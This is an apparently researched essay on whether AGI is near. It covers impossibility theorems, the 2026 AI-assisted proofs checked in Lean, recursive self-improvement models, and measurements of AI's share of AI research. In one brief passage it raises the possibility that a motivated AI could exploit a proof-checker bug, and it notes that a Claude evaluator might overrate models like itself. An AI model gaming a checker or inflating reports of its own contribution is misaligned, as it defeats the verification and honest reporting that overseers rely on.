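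Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out complicated procedures, including encryption, with pen and paper. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, no learner can predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine doesn't need to predict it to match people. Ingenia's program also only has to beat chance on average over all situations, so it could fail completely on a few of them.

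This low bar weakens the claim that existing AI systems fail to meet it. There are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 letters and spaces. Even if a billion billion of them were acceptable replies to a question, a random string would be acceptable only once in 10^125 attempts. A chatbot that gives a sensible answer one time in ten does far better than that. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no particular chatbot could refute it. But for the same reason, it implies nothing about situations of the size that people face.

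Children are also a problem for the conclusion, which covers every learning method. If thinking is computation, a child's brain must be using one of those methods. Children learn to behave like people within a few years, with help from whatever structure evolution has given their brains.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues more broadly from evolution that if producing beings with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event, though a simpler explanation is that the problem was never intractable. But evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour, so this argument doesn't show that such records are enough to produce human-level language.

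Van Rooij has continued to warn psychologists about AI. Radboud University quotes her as saying that researchers can't rely on it "as if it's a cheat code", in connection with a 2026 article she wrote with Guest. That may be good advice even if the proof is unsound.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Proving that it isn't would require a precise mathematical description of it, and the proof would have to account for methods whose built-in assumptions suit human behaviour, as those of some networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy later sorted sceptical arguments by the kind of limit alleged, and many were about learning. He includes LeCun's argument about world models among these, because a large enough network can probably represent such a model, but it is unclear whether it can learn one from text.

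### Theorems about unavoidable errors

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one. They prove that for any list of language models that a computer could generate, there is a set of correct answers that makes every model on the list wrong infinitely often.

If the models and the questions are numbered, the correct answer to question 1 can be chosen to differ from model 1's answer. The correct answer to question 2 can be chosen to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own number onwards. Georg Cantor used a similar trick in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols.

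The proof is valid, but in it the correct answers are defined to contradict the models' outputs, whereas real facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, don't depend on what a model outputs. The theorem shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't establish how often a model must be wrong in the actual one. It also applies to anything whose answers a computer could calculate, which would include people if Deutsch is right about brains.

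A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely be wrong. For example, a model that made mistakes only about powers of two would make infinitely many, but only 20 for numbers up to a million. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues argued in 2025 that, with enough good training data, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as small as they like without contradicting Xu's theorem.

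The 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, which blamed test scoring for encouraging models to guess, also contains a theorem about pretraining. One version concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

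The reason is Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of past observations that appeared exactly once. So about 20% of the questions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The exact bound subtracts several terms, one of which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Developers can therefore escape the bound by training the model to answer "I don't know" more often than the text would suggest. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every other question. Such a program would have little use, but it shows that pretraining causes these errors only in systems that have to guess.

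People would do no better than language models at guessing strangers' birthdays. They also make mistakes in work they know how to do, and in spreadsheet experiments they typically get a few per cent of the cells wrong. Neither Xu's theorem nor Kalai's includes a human error rate, so neither can show that machines must always make more errors than people. The evidence that current models are less reliable than employers need comes from measurements of their performance.

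The mathematician Roger Penrose has used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that people can do something machines cannot. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they can't be following such rules. But they can see this only if they know that the rules are consistent, and mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege had spent two decades on a logical foundation for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. A program can also work out that, if its rules are consistent, the statement is true.

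### Limits on a machine that only has to match people

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of an hour's typed conversation. Only finitely many such conversations exist, so the table of replies is finite, and a machine that used it would converse as well as a person for that hour. Nobody could build it, because a table covering just the first 100 characters would need about 10^143 entries. Block wanted to show that such a machine would not be intelligent despite its behaviour. His example also shows that matching human conversation for a finite time is possible in principle, so a theorem can show only that it would take more memory, computation or data than anyone will have.

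An impossibility result would therefore have to be quantitative to matter to AI developers. It might show that any network trained on fewer than a quadrillion words must fail at some task more often than people do. Kalai's bound comes closest, since researchers can estimate how many facts appear only once in a training set. But it covers only arbitrary facts and models with no training beyond the initial stage. Nobody has a comparable bound for running a company or devising a scientific theory.

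Limits in principle are more relevant to claims about superintelligence than to claims about AGI. However capable a machine becomes, it probably won't be able to break every well-designed code or predict the weather on a particular day next year. People can't do these things either, so a machine with these limits could still have the full breadth of human ability.

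## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about generality

The best evidence of what machines can learn is what they have done, since no theorem settles the question. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and in one case for 167 years. But programs can check proofs, and it is unclear whether the same systems could do comparable work in fields where no program can check the answer.

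### The results, from May to November

According to Understanding AI, the run of results began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four announcements in the autumn concerned more important problems. Each came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a mathematical argument.

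| Date | Result | What the problem asks | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, by OpenAI | Whether the equations for a flowing fluid always have smooth solutions or can break down | OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture, in one of 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | Whether, in a certain kind of puzzle, it is hard to tell if a solution can satisfy nearly all the clues or only a few | It has a Lean certificate, but hardly anyone had understood it on release |
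| 20 November | Riemann Hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge and Claude | Whether the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple estimate | Several independent checkers accept it |
| 23 November | VP differs from VNP, by Anthropic and then OpenAI | Whether the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more arithmetic to compute than the determinant | Both proofs have Lean certificates |

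Some of these results built on earlier work by people. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described parallel work with Alpöge on fluids a few hours before OpenAI's September announcement. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof.

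The October release covered most of mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 "huge results", only some of which had Lean certificates.

A small table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below has the determinant *ad* − *bc* and the permanent *ad* + *bc*. For a 100 by 100 table, each combines about 10^158 products, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes fewer than a million steps. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the two November proofs show the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the arithmetic it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded proving this as a warm-up for the harder question of whether P equals NP.

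### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

A whole number near *x* has roughly a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. The Riemann Hypothesis is the conjecture that the error for primes below *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line.

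AI had already produced a partial result. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as placing every such zero within 3/8 of the line. That limits the error to about *n*^(7/8). When *n* is 10^24, the partial result allows an error of around 10^21, while the full hypothesis allows around 10^12.

Alpöge wrote a four-page letter, which thezvi quotes at length, describing how he and Claude found the full proof. Their argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians find how many times a zero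 repeats, its multiplicity, by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so Stepanov's method had no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes.

Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There they replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have length √X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says Claude made tens of such contributions.

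He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he admitted to a limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, on which the proof partly relies. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with OpenAI's announcement of a determinant result in Stepanov's style, so some of what Alpöge brought to the work may have come from another company's AI.

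Alpöge works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude, and it was about to list its shares, so he had reasons to give the model generous credit. An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much he mattered. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed, though it raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. By November Claude had an expert guide and new results to build on, and the model itself may have been better. Nobody has measured these effects separately. In a press report reproduced by Off the Kuff, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

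### What Lean checks and what people must check

A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Unlike a language model, it does not estimate. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

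Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defined "prime" and accidentally left out 2, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is odd. James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% certain of the Riemann proof on the day it appeared, said that people have to be careful about this.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog, appeared a day after Alpöge's announcement. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof.

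Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude did not add the conclusion as an axiom. The proof also establishes a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, the functions most closely related to the zeta function.

A shared flaw in the checkers remains possible. Aaronson recalls that kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1 and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug, but he saw no sign that this had happened. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* examines a popular claim to have found a fatal error and reports that, according to experts, everything has held up. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved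 on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

The original proof ran to 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, only one of which contained any comments. Volunteers found that deleting unused code would shorten it by at most about 8%. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines, written for readability, and one of about 76,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes Sernau's method as expanding all the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplifying it across the old file boundaries, and folding it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code under human direction.

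Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day. He is also writing an account for human readers, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his second draft was 265 pages long and incomplete. Longer expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages exist, but AI helped write them and nobody has independently reviewed them in full. At the start of December, mathematicians had very good reason to believe the proof was correct but only partly understood why it worked.

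Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may also have proved the hypothesis, without AI and by a completely different route. He had worked on the proof for almost twelve years and released his 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, saying that it was in no state for submission. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, found it credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, one very persistent person was able to prove the hypothesis, though far more slowly than Alpöge and Claude, who took about six weeks.

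### Marcus's comparison with chess

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. He says an exceptional mathematician guided the work throughout, and that mathematics has a proof checker and a vast library of formal results, which fields like medicine lack. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, another success that did not generalize much.

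Human guidance clearly mattered in the Riemann case, but an AGI might have needed it too, contrary to what Marcus suggests. Most definitions of AGI require the ability of a skilled adult, and skilled adults had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. Guidance was also less important elsewhere. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for the classic problem of finding the cheapest network of links that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated their main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", though people still chose the problem and checked the answer.

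The library matters less than Marcus thinks, because AI systems can now build much of the library they need. In a separate project, Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The original Riemann proof was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only 6.6% of it was the final argument. Most of the rest developed background mathematics, much of it missing from Mathlib.

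Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue describes the system poorly, because Claude is a general language model that also writes programs and discusses contracts. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, makes a closer comparison with "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that human experts would not have played and later admired. AlphaGo could only play Go, but its developers went on to use similar training for other games. The worry behind Marcus's comparison still applies, because a system can attempt many kinds of task and be outstanding only where its training was unusually effective.

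### Whether the proof contains new ideas

Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the work introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge's letter describes "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" and the use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts both already existed, so part of the novelty is in combining them.

According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein explains the core argument in 15 steps and finds a surprising connection between primes, elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple case, the only multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 is 0.

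This fits the mathematician Terence Tao's view in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Axiom Math claimed on 29 November to have extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its proof assumes three outside theorems that still need checking, but if it holds up, the method is reusable. Marcus was therefore probably wrong about new ideas, though he hedged and was writing two days after the announcement. It is harder to say whose ideas they were, since Alpöge says one was already present in the toy problem before Claude pulled ahead.

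Marcus's complaint about elegance is weaker now than when he made it. He gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, a number from Alpöge's letter. The next day Alpöge said he had been joking about the written version. By ITHome's rough conversion, the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages.

Other critics want understanding as well as new techniques. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must give people understanding, so these results are not proofs. It is reasonable to want understanding from mathematics, but adopting their definition would not change what the systems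 were able to do.

### Why a checker helps so much

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, and a perfect checker will pick out the correct ones. Now suppose the same model, with the same success rate, is judged only by an expert who recognises every correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. From 5,000 attempts, the expert accepts about 5 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten of the accepted answers is right.

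A checker also lets a system build safely on its own work. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses about 29,500 smaller theorems. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong and nobody could find the errors, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Because Lean checked each theorem, Claude could correct any errors before relying on it. Most fields have no comparable check, which is a good reason not to infer from the proof's length that AI could carry out an equally long project in business or medicine.

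Aaronson noted in November that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, while several without them had. Lean checks a proof's logic but not the quality of its writing, which lagged behind. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper "horribly written", with citations that were often irrelevant, but she thought there was a lot to learn from its strange construction.

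But Claude's suggestion about √X suggests that its ability isn't limited to what a program can check. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it can't measure how promising a half-formed plan is. Claude apparently had a useful sense of which route to try, as good mathematicians do. Training on checkable problems may have produced that sense as a by-product. If so, similar training could produce good judgement in other fields too, though so far the evidence for this comes from within mathematics.

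### The test that people had named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the Riemann Hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", the mathematical result that people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. Part of his argument is that a company that tries thousands of open problems and publishes its successes may have found only the ones that suit its systems. That concern doesn't apply to a problem that people picked out decades earlier for its difficulty. Aaronson similarly holds sceptics to the standard they would have accepted twenty years ago.

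Naming a test in advance makes its result harder to explain away, but it doesn't show that the test measures generality. Marcus also made a prediction in advance. He said in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and on his account the Riemann proof is to be expected.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Marcus about where the methods work, and expects them to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Unlike Marcus, he thinks this category is large enough to be dangerous, because it includes making AI better at making AI. Much of AI research does produce results that a program can measure, such as the speed of a piece of code or a network's prediction error on text it has not seen. But testing an idea for pretraining may mean training a large network for weeks, whereas the fastest checker accepted the entire Riemann proof in just over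 three minutes. An idea that works in a small network may also fail in a larger one, and a program cannot check whether a research question was worth asking.

### Results from fields without a checker

AI has also improved at work that only people can judge. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work at least as good in 39% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2's in 71% four months later, in December 2025. GDPval gives models clear instructions and the files they need. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, which took people 29 hours on average. In October 2025, human evaluators accepted only 2.5% of the best system's projects. These results show that progress does not require an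 automatic checker. Both predate the models behind the proofs, so they do not show how far the newest systems have come.

Laboratory scientists check ideas by experiment, which is slow. In February 2025 Google reported that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing the same answer but had not yet published it. However, an earlier paper by the team already contained an important part of the answer. Without the team's experiments, nobody would have known that the proposal was right.

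AI companies could run experiments now that might provide better evidence. Anthropic could give the model that worked with Alpöge everything that mathematicians had published by 6 October and ask it for a proof without his guidance. A success would remove much of Marcus's first objection. A company could also test whether the ability carries over to other fields by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises mathematics, and having people judge their legal or medical work without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy that practised mathematics did clearly better, Yudkowsky's category would be too narrow. If the two did equally well, Marcus would have strong support. In science, researchers could record an AI system's predictions before doing the experiments and publish the failures along with the successes.

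## Whether AI systems could find the missing ideas themselves

If current methods lack something essential, AI systems might find it before people do, since they now do a good deal of the research at the companies that build them. Sceptics usually assume that people will have to find it, so this possibility weakens every argument that AGI is not near because an idea is missing. Someone can accept that prediction and reinforcement learning will never produce an AGI and still expect one soon, because systems trained that way may invent a method that does.

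Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems helping to build better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system trained only to raise benchmark scores might find a way to learn from little data and to change its weights while in use. Sceptics say current systems lack both abilities. But the paper also calls it plausible that such systems will keep making measurable gains without a breakthrough of this kind. A sceptic could argue that we should expect this, because a system without the key ability may need that ability to invent it.

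The strength of the sceptic's answer depends on which ability AI systems lack. A model whose weights stay fixed can still write a new training procedure and test it on another network, so it could help build a system that keeps learning even though it can't do so itself. The answer is much stronger if the missing ability is creating explanations, as Deutsch believes, because a new principle of learning would itself be an explanation.

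People might also come up with the missing idea themselves and use AI to test it. Suppose a team has 300 ideas, and only the last one it tests works. At five tests a month, the team will need five years to find it. If AI agents let it test 20 a month, it will need 15 months. But the faster testing helps only if the right idea is among the 300.

### When the loop sustains itself

AI research that uses AI forms a loop:

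1. An AI system helps researchers find better algorithms, including network designs and training procedures.
2. With better algorithms, the same computing power produces a more capable system.
3. The more capable system gives more help with the next improvement.
4. The next improvement is harder to find, because researchers have already made the easier ones.

Progress speeds up only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues express this with *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, training a system to a given level takes half as much computing power. With the number of researchers and computers held constant, acceleration sustains itself if

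a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage by which yearly improvement in *A* rises when *A* is 1% higher and AI gives no additional help. The faster ideas become harder to find, the lower it is.
- b is the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when AI systems are 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage by which AI systems become more capable when *A* is 1% higher.

Here are two invented loops that differ only in how much better AI systems help research:

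| | Fading loop | Growing loop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| a + b × c | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Months for each doubling of *A* | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the fading loop, a doubling of *A* multiplies yearly improvement by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes about 1.4 times as long. In the growing loop, a doubling of *A* multiplies yearly improvement by 2.8, so the next doubling takes less time. If the total were exactly 1, every doubling would take 12 months.

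Progress could slow down even if AI systems did all the research, as the fading loop shows. A machine able to design better machines therefore might not set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that a is well below 1, so AI's help would have to make up the difference.

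The growing loop can't continue forever either. It would fit an infinite number of doublings into only 41 months, so b or c must eventually fall. This could happen if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose half the cost of training comes from work that AI can make more efficient and half from work that it can't. If AI makes its half 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

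### How close the loop is to that condition

Nobody has good measurements of a, b and c, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition to require that the product of three other quantities exceed 1.

The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of about 1. The second is the number of points a system gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (2.7 is roughly the base of natural logarithms), which they put at 6.5. The third is the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra point. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point must make research at least 15% more productive.

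There is almost no direct evidence on this last quantity, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If they got no benefit from the earlier model, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

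On these figures the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and the paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the benefit of each additional point has probably been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. If that figure is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

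Even a self-sustaining loop might not find the missing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could keep getting better at making training cheaper while remaining unable to learn a new job.

### Running experiments

The companies' own measurements mostly cover everyday research work, such as writing code, starting training runs and finding out why some fail. Epoch AI's classification of AI research tasks separates writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run next.

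Anthropic announced on 17 September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means it does large portions of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

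Claude also did the rating. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. A model might well overrate the contribution of models like itself. The steep rise is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage, as long as any overrating stayed about constant throughout.

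The level of AI involvement being measured matters as much as who does the rating. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is far past that threshold if collaboration with Claude counts, but only about halfway to it if Claude has to lead the work.

OpenAI made a similar announcement on 6 September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged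 which tasks had succeeded.

OpenAI also says that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. For example, if agents do 80% of a project ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the project finishes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the project would finish only five times faster.

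### Improving a known method

METR's study of Anthropic measures how fast the company's models improve, which is more useful than measuring how much of the work AI does. Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its own pace. After examining internal data for 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, METR reported on 5 November that progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times its earlier speed.

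Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's own figure, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, but it excluded the unreleased models. In informal polls, employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

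METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But a self-sustaining loop has to speed up without any growth in computing power or staff, and Anthropic's resources were still growing. The study is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a smaller test of what AI agents can do alone. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each 1% gain had taken very roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. But the company Prime Intellect has reported that agents beat its human baseline in a large automated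 search on the same problem.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent in this kind of work to a robot helping to pick apples. The robot can strip the lower branches quickly, but its speed there is a poor guide to how many apples it will pick once only the high ones are left. For the same reason, the first year of AI-assisted research is a poor guide to later progress. A more capable agent might solve harder problems, but it would still be working within an approach that people had devised.

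### Proposing a new principle

Finding a new principle requires choosing a question, inventing possible answers, and recognising when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of these skills. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data.

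Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper on each question. It could search the web, but the original authors' findings weren't online. Those authors then graded both papers as conference reviewers and rejected them, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty servers, used hundreds of hours of graphics-processor time and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable, and the authors recognised them as similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then chose or rejected methods too early. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, largely because of small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no method of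 the kind could work. One author called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also received many critical reviews from other AI systems, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, and this weakness might shrink quickly. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

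Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions and saw most of the same failures. They did not test Anthropic's strongest model, and the study predates the release of GPT-6 Astra. The agents had days for questions that had taken the authors months, though the agents stopped exploring long before time ran out.

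Other evidence on research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, specialists in language processing rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. But when other researchers spent over 100 hours carrying out each idea, the ratings of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas.

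None of these studies tested whether AI can propose a new basic principle of learning. The two NeurIPS questions were much less ambitious, and an agent that can't answer them is unlikely to manage the harder task alone. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest this limit may not be permanent, since Claude seems to have contributed real ideas to the Riemann proof under an expert's guidance.

A company that had made such a discovery might also keep it secret. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap". However, METR had seen the removed evidence and still concluded that AI could not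 yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

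## How forecasts depend on the definition and on the methods

Someone who thinks that current methods will fall short can still expect AGI soon, if people or AI systems find what is missing in time. A simple formula keeps these two routes apart:

P(AGI by year T) = s × f + (1 − s) × g

- s is the chance that iterative improvement of current methods is enough to reach AGI.
- f is the chance that AGI arrives by year T if it is enough.
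- g is the chance that AGI arrives by year T if it is not enough, because somebody finds a new principle and builds on it by then.

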